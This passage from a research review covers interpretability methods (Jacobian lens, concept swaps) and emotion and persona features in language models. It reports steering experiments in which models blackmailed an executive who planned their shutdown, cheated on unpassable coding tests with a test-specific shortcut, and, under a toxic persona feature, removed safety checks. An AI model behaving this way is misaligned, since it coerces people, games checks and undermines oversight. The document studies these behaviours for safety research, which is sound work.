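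With 32 token-copying heads ablated, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy a literary sentence exactly. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest, but kept the meaning. Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression.

The concept-copying heads also carry content from one language to another. The researchers recorded the outputs of these heads while Llama-2-7b translated the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, then patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". When the researchers instead patched the outputs of the heads that carry the task, the output language changed but the word being translated did not. The concept-copying heads seem to carry word meanings rather than particular tokens. All these tests use words and names that appear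 in the prompt, so they don't show how a model represents anger in a scene where the word never appears.

### The Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs require a large transcoder and a lot of manual work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a way to read intermediate steps using only the model's derivatives.

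Take the residual stream h at some layer ℓ and position t. A small change to it will change the final-layer vector at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes these changes to a first approximation. Gurnee and colleagues compute it for 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each and average over prompts, over positions t, and over all current and later positions t′:

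J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

They then apply this matrix to an activation, followed by the usual normalization and unembedding:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The result ranks every token by how strongly, on average, the activation promotes its output now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, meaning that later layers leave the vector unchanged.

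In the toy model used earlier to explain the logit lens, a later block turned the anger direction (2, 1) into (−1, 1). Suppose that this happens in one prompt out of four, and that the direction passes through unchanged in the other three. The average is then (1.25, 1), and without normalization the scores are:

furious 3.5, angry 2.5, the 3, calm −2.5

"Furious" ranks first, although the direction makes it less likely in one of the four prompts. Gurnee and colleagues average across prompts to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one context. A J-lens readout therefore doesn't predict the effect on any particular prompt.

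Including later positions also lets the readout show words that the model isn't about to write. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top token across a range of layers was "orange". The readout switched to "edly", the rest of the word, only in the last few layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in that order, from earlier to later layers. "Orange", 21 and 42 were neither copied from the input nor predictions of the next token.

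The J-lens shows mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In later layers, it revealed known intermediate steps more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets of test prompts, though only modestly so on two. The tuned lens did worse than both. It is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate step.

### Swapping one word's direction for another's

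A word can appear in a readout without the model using it. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues change the activation along J-lens vectors, the directions that the lens associates with individual tokens. To swap two tokens, they calculate how much of each token's vector the activation contains and exchange the amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest of it stays the same.

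When Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed its answer from 8 to 6. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. On 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

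Swapping the intermediate ("spider") took effect earlier than swapping the answer ("8"), by a median of about 17 percent, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. If the first swap changed the answer directly, because the "spider" vector contains some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The model can also use the same vector to answer several kinds of question. When the researchers replaced the vector for France with the one for China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the correct answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly present in the J-lens readout, and swaps between number words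 succeeded least often.

Gurnee and colleagues also built directions for concepts without using the J-lens, by averaging activations and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each direction into a part that a small number of J-lens vectors can reconstruct and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6–7% of the variance in the first experiment and about 10–15% in the second. The table gives the share of swaps that worked:

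| What they swapped | Model names an item it was told to think of | Model answers a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the words | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the concept directions | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept directions | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The naming result is nearly expected by definition, since the J-lens finds directions that make the model say a word. The two-step result is more informative because the answer is a different word from the one swapped. Even there, some advantage for the J-lens part is unsurprising, because it consists of directions with large effects on the output, while an average difference can include information that is correlated with the concept but has no effect.

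Other tests found that a concept can be in the readout without affecting a task, and that the model can use information the readout doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then said the language was French when asked, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" appeared in the readout during that task too. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width while no numbers appeared in the readout. When it was asked how many characters the line had, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer.

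Ablation gave a similar result across a wider range of tasks. At each position in a band of layers, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors, except those for tokens that the unaltered model was likely to output next. Removing them from the widest band reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage hardly changed, while performance on translation, summarization and analogies fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

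Few SAE features have a writing direction that lines up with J-lens vectors, and most of the others are low-level syntax and bookkeeping features. If an "anger" feature lined up with the J-lens vector for "angry", the model could put that feature into words. This alignment wouldn't mean the feature detects anger well, but the swap experiments suggest it might do more than promote "angry".

### Reviews of the Jacobian lens

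In a public review written at Anthropic's request, an outside researcher found the evidence for stored intermediate steps convincing, especially in the arithmetic, rhyming and two-step examples, but doubted that the J-lens gives direct access to them. A model might well have a single direction for "twenty-two" even if the number takes two tokens, and averaging over many prompts will add noise to the directions the lens does find. The reviewer saw the J-lens as a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, with errors that probably matter more for interventions than for readouts.

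The reviewer also considered a simpler explanation of the country swaps. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, in which case a swap would alter part of the answer without any two-step reasoning. Swaps of the intermediate work earlier than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation. But when the reviewer's team repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate on some prompts, so the conclusion may hold less well for other models.

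Results are harder to interpret when the model writes long texts after an intervention. In one scenario, an AI system learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that recognizing the test helped to prevent blackmail. The reviewer pointed out that the intervention may only stop the model from writing that it is in a test, and that this omission could change the rest of the text. But the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test, so the reviewer still expected some effect of the kind the paper describes.

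Gurnee and colleagues accept many of these limits. They describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, and report that they can't interpret some of its readouts. They note that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. They recommend the lens as one tool for monitoring models but don't claim that it would catch every plan.

### Concepts that need several tokens

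The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it would return words even if the model's concepts were unrelated to words. Finding "spider" in a readout therefore doesn't show that the model represents the word "spider". The leg-counting swap suggests that the vector also carries information about the animal. In a Chinese question about the opposite of "small", swapping the vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". A vector named after an English word can therefore determine which word the model produces in another language.

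A single idea can also appear in the readout as many words. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list, the readout included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the list continued with words from one category, nearly all of the list's 80 words appeared in the readout within the first few items, most of them before the model had read them. The model was probably representing the category, which the lens could only display as words that belong to it.

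The J-lens is ambiguous when a concept has no token of its own. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", which could equally be the start of "black hole". Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tried a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word. They averaged the model's activations at that point, subtracted the average for the other words and corrected for how activations vary in general. Sadeghi and Becker used the same formula for their family of detection and steering directions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven", the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. It didn't change when they instead swapped the J-lens vectors of the two names' first tokens.

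The template lens needs a list of words in advance and hundreds of runs for each word. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces a method called Concept Lens that avoids this. One prompt in the paper describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the model should represent the concept of a black hole before it answers "event horizon". In Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens gives this token and the prompt back to the model, which completes the token into several candidates, including "black hole".

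To score a candidate concept, Gong and colleagues insert it into a fixed text with an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the statement that Paris is the capital of France. They average the activations over that unrelated statement and subtract the usual activations there, which should leave mainly what the model retains about the candidate. They then find a vector at the layer they want to read that has the same effect as this result, according to the J-lens. They score the candidate by how well this vector's effect matches that of the original activation, and rank candidates and ordinary tokens together.

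The researchers tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 prompts that each involved an unstated concept several tokens long. Concept Lens ranked the concept in the top ten on 36.6% of prompts when it used the J-lens, and on 54.5% when it used another token-based lens called the R-lens. The template lens reached 21.7%. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten on 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. The method therefore fails mostly because its candidates don't include the right phrase. A prompt counts as a success if the concept reaches the top ten at any layer within a band, so the rates would be lower for a single layer.

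Gong and colleagues also took 500 words that are normally one token and split each in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector they derived from the pieces was closest to the J-lens vector for the correct word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases. The method can therefore recover a word from its pieces, but this test doesn't separate the idea of an airport from the word, because it compares the derived vector with a direction that promotes "airport". Replacing the derived vector for one whole concept with that for another moved the models' answers towards those that fit the replacement, as Gurnee and colleagues found for single tokens.

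Some of the phrases Concept Lens finds don't correspond to anything in the model's answer. A model gave the same answer, that Noor is the youngest, to two versions of a puzzle about people's ages, one consistent and one contradictory. Concept Lens returned "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one. It uses the original activation to propose the first token of each phrase and to rank the phrases. But the model completes the phrases with the puzzle still in its context, so their wording may come partly from the prompt rather than from the activation.

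## Emotion features: affect or emotion words

Researchers can test a "Texas" feature by swapping in California and checking whether the model's answer becomes Sacramento. An "anger" feature has no such answer to check, because an angry scene can continue in many ways and need not contain any particular word. Two studies examined emotion features in other ways. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) derived directions from stories that convey an emotion without naming it, then looked at which words those directions promote. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and de Oliveira, 2026) started mostly with features that promote emotion words, then tested whether they make a model write emotional scenes.

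### Stories that never name the emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, body language, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. In one "desperate" story, a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his games console to a pawn shop, chewing his cheek until he tastes blood.

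The team then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is a difference of means:

emotion vector = average for stories with that emotion − average across all emotions

The stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics, much as Keeman crosses emotions with situations. A cancelled surprise party, for example, appears in calm stories as well as angry ones, so the subtraction should remove most of what comes from the topic. The researchers also collected activations from emotionally neutral dialogues and removed the main directions in which those varied from every emotion vector. Readings were noisier without this step, but the main findings stayed the same.

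The stories still contain many words and phrases associated with emotions. In two of the five published "surprised" stories, a character's jaw goes slack, and in two of the five "nervous" stories, a character wipes sweaty palms on their jeans. A vector could partly encode stock phrases like these. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly activate on the parts of a story that express or imply the emotion, but they expect some confounds from the dataset to remain.

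Although the stories don't contain the emotion words, the vectors promote them. Under the logit lens, the top tokens for "angry" include "anger", "rage" and "fury", and those for "desperate" include "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". The match is sometimes less direct. The top five for "calm" include "relax" but not "calm", and the top five for "surprised" include a Chinese character for shaking or shock. A direction computed from scenes without the word "angry" can therefore promote that word, so a feature whose top tokens are emotion words may still encode the emotion.

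The arrangement of the vectors is less informative. Their main axis of variation correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second axis correlates at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is. But Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple embedding of the emotion words would show a similar structure.

### A dangerous dose in an unchanged sentence

In a large collection of documents and conversations, the vectors activate most strongly on passages that illustrate the matching emotion. Such passages may well name the emotion, so the researchers also wrote 12 prompts that only imply one. In the prompt for "desperate", someone has been out of work for 18 months and just received an eviction notice. They measured activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model replies, and each vector generally responded most to its own scenario. A few prompts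 still contain words that hint at the emotion. The person with the wedding anniversary feels "grateful", and the one who forgot a birthday feels "terrible".

A better test changes only a number in the prompt. In one template, a user has taken some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the same research, reports that the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, while the "calm" vector became less active. A vector that only detected fear words would be equally active at every dose.

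In a second version, the user feels great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, and wants help getting more. The user sounds equally cheerful either way, but the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. Early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that changed. It appeared in later layers, where the model had combined the dose with the rest of the message, so the vector probably wasn't just responding to a larger number.

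The team also tested whether the vectors respond to negated emotions, as a word detector would respond to "angry" in "Nobody was angry." They compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. At the emotion word, the early-layer vectors responded to both, but in later layers the response to the negated version fell to nearly zero. A researcher could therefore conclude that these vectors detect words or that they track meaning, depending on whether they looked only at early layers or only at later ones.

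Two other tests gave similar results. The "happy" vector's late-layer activation on identical sentences about a couple's anniversary party depended on whether their marriage had earlier been described as going well or badly. In 16 short texts about two people with different emotions, a later reference to one person reactivated the vector for that person's emotion but not the other's. Vectors that responded only to the current word would not produce either result.

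### Whose emotion the vectors track

At any point, the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text that comes next. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the tone of the reply, such as one from a user who plans to drive all night without having slept. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those at the colon before the reply (r = 0.11). The colon readings correlated more strongly with the emotional content of the reply's first 20 tokens (r = 0.87) than the earlier readings did (r = 0.59).

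Part of the Tylenol result therefore has another possible explanation. The "terrified" vector may be active at the colon because the model is about to write an alarmed reply, and it may contribute to that tone. But the difference between the doses also appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. The vectors therefore seem to represent more than the next token, though they may not represent a lasting judgement of the situation.

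An anger monitor would therefore have to read the "angry" vector at the right point in the text. On the customer's words, the vector should reflect the customer's anger, but just before the reply it will mostly reflect how the model is about to respond. The team found a separate set of vectors for the emotion of whoever isn't speaking, and these were nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the current speaker. Both sets also worked for characters called "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set is specific to the Assistant.

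Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a vector that would consistently show a character's emotion, even when it wasn't relevant. They trained a classifier to choose between 15 emotions in dialogues, including some in which characters hid their feelings. On new dialogues of the same kind, it was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% when the characters discussed neutral topics, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They suspect it had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. They found no evidence of a persistent emotional state, though one could exist in a form their methods miss.

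### Effects on preferences, blackmail and cheating

If an emotion vector mainly promoted its own vocabulary, steering with it should have little effect on decisions that don't involve those words. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. The model chose between two activities at a time by answering "A" or "B", and the team converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The "blissful" vector was more active for activities the model preferred (r = 0.71), and the "hostile" vector was more active for those it avoided (r = −0.74).

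They then added a vector while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of these activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 means that an option chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time. The vectors acted on the descriptions of the activities, and the model answered with a single letter, so directly promoting words like "happy" wouldn't explain the effect.

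Across the 35 vectors tested, the more strongly a vector correlated with liking an activity, the more steering with it increased the preference for that activity (r = 0.85). A single axis from unpleasant to pleasant would produce much the same pattern, even if the model had no separate representations of bliss and pride.

The blackmail tests distinguish between emotions more clearly. They use versions of the scenario described earlier, in which an AI system can blackmail an executive over an affair. The team also gave the model coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass and recorded how often it cheated. The table shows the results for one scenario and one coding task, at a steering strength of 0.05 times the average size of the activations:

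| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the good–bad axis alone can't explain these results. General damage to the model's activations is also unlikely to explain them, because equally small amounts of steering with "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects.

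In one published coding transcript, the task was to add up a list of numbers faster than an honest solution could. With the "desperate" vector turned up, the model noticed that most of the test lists had evenly spaced numbers and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. Its reasoning showed no visible desperation. Anthropic reports that this happened in some cases, without giving a rate, and describes such reasoning as composed and methodical. The vector changed what the model did without filling the text with "desperate" and "urgent", although the lens ranks these tokens near the top.

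The name "desperate" may still be too narrow. The characters in the stories are often running out of options, so the vector could encode that kind of situation as much as the feeling. In one coding session, the vector became active when the model's text mentioned how much of its token budget it had used. The "surprised" vector became active when a user claimed to have attached a contract but it was missing, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that this vector may respond broadly to violated assumptions.

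The blackmail tests used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognises the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone. The researchers say that emotion vectors are only one of many influences on such behaviour, and that their results don't imply that the model feels anything. All the results come from a single model whose activations outside researchers can't inspect.

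### Emotion vectors in small models

Outside researchers can run similar tests on open models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested 20 of the 171 emotions in nine such models, which have 124 million to 3 billion parameters.

Steering with emotion vectors changed the text consistently across these models, according to manual inspection and a separate emotion classifier. But subtracting the average across emotions, the method Sofroniew and colleagues used, didn't order the vectors from unpleasant to pleasant. Each vector came from only 10 generated stories or three passages, compared with 1,200 stories for Claude, so the amount of text may explain the difference, as well as the size of the models.

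Steering the small models sometimes produced tokens in other languages. This could happen because the emotion direction isn't specific to English or because steering pushed the activations outside their normal range, so the result is weak evidence for either reading.

### Features chosen for the words they promote

Presa and de Oliveira define a "naming-gate" as an SAE feature whose writing direction, read through the logit lens, has words for an emotion as its top-ranked words. They searched for such features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using public SAEs from near the middle of each model, with about 131,000 features each.

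Their check has three stages. First, they score every feature by how strongly it promotes a set of words such as "anger", "fury" and "wrath", as measured by the lens, and keep the top 15. Second, a language model reads each candidate's 25 most promoted tokens and rates from 1 to 10 how well they fit the emotion. Third, they steer with the best two candidates while the model writes a scene. Five language models, including the one that rated the tokens, then each choose one of 12 emotions for the text. The scene counts as a hit if at least three of the five choose the intended emotion.

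The third stage sometimes contradicted the first two. One Llama feature that promotes "comedy" and "comedian" was rated 10, but two of its three steered scenes came out as embarrassment. Another that promotes "beauty" was also rated 10, but steering with it produced awe instead of aesthetic appreciation.

Presa and de Oliveira sort the features that passed into three classes. Lexical features promote words for the emotion, atmospheric ones promote words for a setting or mood, and suffix features promote word endings. These are some of the Llama features:

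| Emotion | Class | Most promoted tokens | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment | Lexical | embarrassment, shame, humiliation | 4 of 5 |
| Confusion | Lexical | clarify, misconception, confusion | 3 of 3 |
| Awe | Atmospheric | atmospheric, feeling, impact | 3 of 3 |
| Sadness | Atmospheric | no clear pattern | 5 of 5 |
| Horror | Suffix | -lessly, -fully, -fulness | 7 of 7 |

The awe, sadness and horror features don't meet the definition of a naming-gate, because words for the emotion aren't at the top of their lists. Presa and de Oliveira suggest that later layers turn the atmosphere into awe, and that the suffixes pull the model towards words such as "relentlessly" and "fearfully". Both explanations are plausible but untested. The lens is also less reliable this far from the output, so the suffixes may be weak evidence of how the horror feature works.

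The counts don't establish which class is most common in the model. Six of the twelve Llama features, either new or replacements, came from a search that ranks features by emotion words, and all six are lexical or partly lexical. Such a search will tend to miss features that produce an emotion without directly promoting its vocabulary.

### The feature that fired on confused scenes

Presa and de Oliveira used a different method to find their first candidate for confusion. They looked for features that were unusually active on scenes written to convey confusion, and chose the Llama feature that ranked highest. Steering with it produced no confused scenes in seven attempts, and further attempts at other strengths and with other kinds of prompt also failed. At first they concluded that the model's training had blocked the expression of confusion.

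A simpler explanation is that the feature represents streets, since its top tokens under the lens were "street", "city" and "sidewalk". Steering with it produced scenes of people lost in a city. The test set had only five scenes per emotion, so a street feature could easily have ranked first for confusion if some of the confused characters were lost in the streets. Pairing confusion with several settings, as Keeman's scenes do for other emotions, would have helped to reveal this.

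A search by promoted tokens then found the feature in the table, and steering with it produced confusion in all three scenes. As a control, Presa and de Oliveira had also steered with features picked at random. The judges chose confusion for six of seven texts from one of these features, but the texts were just incoherent. A feature can therefore pass the confusion test by disrupting the model's writing, which makes the success of the feature in the table hard to interpret.

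The same problem affects their claim that aesthetic appreciation and confusion lie close together in the models. One Llama feature produced aesthetic appreciation in all three scenes at strength 8 and confusion in all three at strength 14. Presa and de Oliveira think the higher strength crossed a boundary between neighbouring emotions, but it may just have made the text incoherent.

### "Self" features that also produce emotions

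Presa and de Oliveira also catalogued 11 "self" features in each model, which change how the model talks about itself in the first person. One Llama feature produces phrases like "As a language model, I do not", another produces autobiographical text about post-war Detroit, and a third produces a reverent, grateful voice. They found the first of these by comparing prompts about being an AI assistant with prompts such as "I felt the cold".

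Turning up the assistant feature made Llama's institutional tone stronger. Turning it down, at any of ten strengths, didn't stop the model from denying that it has feelings, and much stronger suppression made the text collapse. When the assistant feature was turned down and the reverent feature turned up, one of 25 texts described first-person experience without a disclaimer, and nine of 25 passed a looser test that allowed a disclaimer first. The assistant feature can promote the denial, but the model evidently doesn't need it to deny having feelings.

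Presa and de Oliveira divide features into selves, which carry voice and culture, and gates, which carry emotion. They call this division a tendency with exceptions, because some selves also produced emotion. Turned up by itself, the Detroit feature produced scenes that the judges classified as adoration, and the assistant feature produced disgust. The corresponding assistant feature in Gemma produced fear. Presa and de Oliveira also say that a feature's role can change with the prompt and the steering strength.

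Some emotions also seemed to require several features. Combining an excitement feature with the reverent self made Llama write joyful scenes, and all five judges recognised joy in all three texts. In Gemma, a single feature was enough. The Llama pair was the best of five combinations tried for joy, so others might also work, and the result doesn't establish that joy in Llama consists of these two parts.

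Another Llama self feature appears to make the model's writing show emotions instead of naming them, and Gemma has a feature with a similar effect. When Presa and de Oliveira turned up the Gemma feature in a scene about a couple breaking up over dinner, the text described clinking silverware and an untouched plate of pasta, with no emotion words. Llama's version was less restrained and included the phrase "melancholy veil". These samples don't show how reliably either feature works, but they suggest that a direction can influence how openly emotions are named in a scene.

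### Four languages

Presa and de Oliveira tested the 12 main gates of each model in English, French, Spanish and German, with two texts per language. In Gemma, 11 of the 12 gates produced the intended emotion in all eight texts, and the gate for aesthetic appreciation did so in five. But much of the text wasn't in the language of the prompt. With the sadness gate, text that began in French soon switched to English ("Le décès of a friend. We lost a friend."). With the anger gate, French, Spanish and German prompts all led to loops of "and" and "angry".

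The judges accepted both text that used English emotion words and text that conveyed the emotion in another language. Gemma's results therefore fit a feature that promotes English emotion words at least as well as one that conveys the emotion across languages.

Llama mostly kept to the language of the prompt, but some gates failed outside English. The paper's summary says that nine gates were universal, two were partial and two worked only in English, which makes 13 gates out of 12. The results for individual gates give a different count:

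| Hits in eight texts | Llama gates |
|---|---|
| 8 | anger, calmness, embarrassment, boredom, confusion |
| 7 | sadness, awe, excitement |
| 6 | amusement, satisfaction |
| 2 (English only) | horror, aesthetic appreciation |

The horror and satisfaction gates both promote English suffixes. The horror gate failed in the other three languages, but the satisfaction gate worked in French and Spanish, so the suffixes alone may not explain the horror gate's failure. The embarrassment gate promotes English words, yet it produced embarrassed scenes in all four languages, written almost entirely in the language of the prompt, so its effect can't come only from raising the logits of those English words. The later layers may use the direction to choose suitable words in each language, but the test doesn't distinguish a scene full of French words for shame from one that conveys embarrassment without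 them.

A search for gates specific to one language found only one that worked, a Gemma feature that promotes the German word "still", meaning quiet or calm. It produced calm scenes in German at low strength and confusion at higher strengths. The search relied on single tokens, so it could easily have missed gates in French and Spanish, where Gemma splits many emotion words, such as "tristesse", into two tokens.

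### What the judges can tell apart

Presa and de Oliveira argue that their results are very unlikely to be due to chance. In the extended test, the judges chose from 15 emotions. If each of the five guessed at random, the probability that at least three would choose the intended emotion is

10 × (1/15)³ × (14/15)² + 5 × (1/15)⁴ × (14/15) + (1/15)⁵ ≈ 0.0027

For two texts in a row, the probability is about 7 in a million. This rules out guessing by the judges, which was unlikely anyway because all five read the same text. It would be more useful to know how often an unrelated feature would produce text that they assign to the intended emotion. Presa and de Oliveira used only two random features per test, and one of those scored six out of seven for confusion. They acknowledge that about 50 would give a proper baseline.

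The number of texts is also small. Gemma's 12 main gates are based on two English texts each, and seven of Llama's are based on three each. For the harder emotions, Presa and de Oliveira tried several features and strengths and reported the best, which makes a chance success more likely than the calculation assumes. They haven't compared the judges' choices with those of human readers.

Even with more texts, the judges would struggle to tell an emotion from its vocabulary, as did the judge in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test. At a very high strength, one Gemma feature produced words for envy without a coherent scene, and the judges still chose envy. They also took the loops of "angry" for anger.

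A word count gives some evidence that the features do more than promote emotion words. In the extended test, Llama used standard emotion words 1.89 times as often as Gemma. Gemma's scenes for six emotions, including joy and anxiety, contained none of these words, but the judges still recognised joy and anxiety in scenes from Gemma. They may have relied on associated words such as "laughter". The next step would be to remove emotion words and their close associates from the steered texts before judging, and to do the same with texts from a large set of random features.

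## Persona features: character or characteristic wording

Researchers also name features after characters and traits, such as "toxic persona" or "assistant". Turning up such a feature may change what a model recommends and chooses, or it may only make the text sound like the character. When a model replies to a bored user with plans for world domination, it's hard to tell which has happened. It's easier to tell when the model gives dangerous advice in an ordinary tone, or when it can answer only with a single letter.

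### Features behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes. It then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then looked for features that could explain it.

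The team, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that had not yet learned to act as a chat assistant. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and calculated for each feature:

change = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before

They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Steering away from these ten features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

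The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it fires most on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. Its peak strength was higher on a jailbreak of that kind than on one of another kind in about 93% of comparisons. The tokens where it fires most are often not the ones that make a passage toxic, so it doesn't look like a detector for particular words.

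The feature's output is harder to interpret. Under the logit lens, the feature promotes "killing", "attackers" and "executions", and the steered model sounds like a comically evil character. When a user asked it to design a religion, it recommended ritual sacrifice. The grader rated how evil each answer was, so a model that only adopted a villain's voice would score high. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, which is a tone. The grader could set aside obviously satirical answers, but it had to count harmful ones even if the model seemed to be joking. A change of style could therefore explain a good part of these steering results.

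### Bad advice in an ordinary voice

The fine-tuning data offer a better test. One of the incorrect answers tells a person who gets nosebleeds in the sauna to take aspirin beforehand to thin their blood. This is dangerous, but it reads like any other health advice. Wang and colleagues turned up the toxic persona feature in the original model and measured how well the model predicted such answers:

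loss = −(average log-probability of each token in the answer)

The loss fell on every incorrect-advice dataset and rose on almost every correct-advice dataset. A feature that only promoted villainous words like "killing" should have made both kinds of advice harder to predict, so promoting such words can't explain this result.

A subtle change of style might also explain why a persona feature favours incorrect answers. In the published examples, the incorrect answers often sound more certain than the correct ones. They tell people they don't need a doctor, while the correct answers say it would be wise to see one. A feature that removed caution would therefore favour the incorrect answers even if it had nothing to do with a character. Comparing right and wrong answers that sound equally certain would help to show whether the feature encodes a character or only this style.

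Turning up the toxic persona feature also changed GPT-4o's behaviour in other tasks. The model more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its objective, and more often made up answers about events it couldn't know about. It did not bluff more often about using tools it lacked. On a wider set of prompts, the feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. A feature that encodes a character should change several kinds of behaviour in ways that fit that character, and the toxic persona feature comes fairly close. The evidence comes from one model whose activations outside researchers can't inspect.

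### Answers of a single letter

In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) partly replicated the work using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They averaged each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before and after fine-tuning. From 131,072 features, they took the 200 whose writing directions best matched the difference between the two averages.

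To measure what these features do, the researchers wrote 32 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. One is about a lost wallet containing $500, where option A is to keep the cash and option B is to return it. The model must answer with a single letter, and the researchers record the probability it gives the misaligned option while steering it with these features.

This rules out the simplest explanation based on wording, because the ratio of the two letters' probabilities depends only on their own logits. If a feature raises the logit of "chaos" by 5 and doesn't change those of "A" and "B", both letters become less likely, but their ratio stays the same. Arditi and Chen also used only steering strengths at which the valid letters kept at least half of the total probability.

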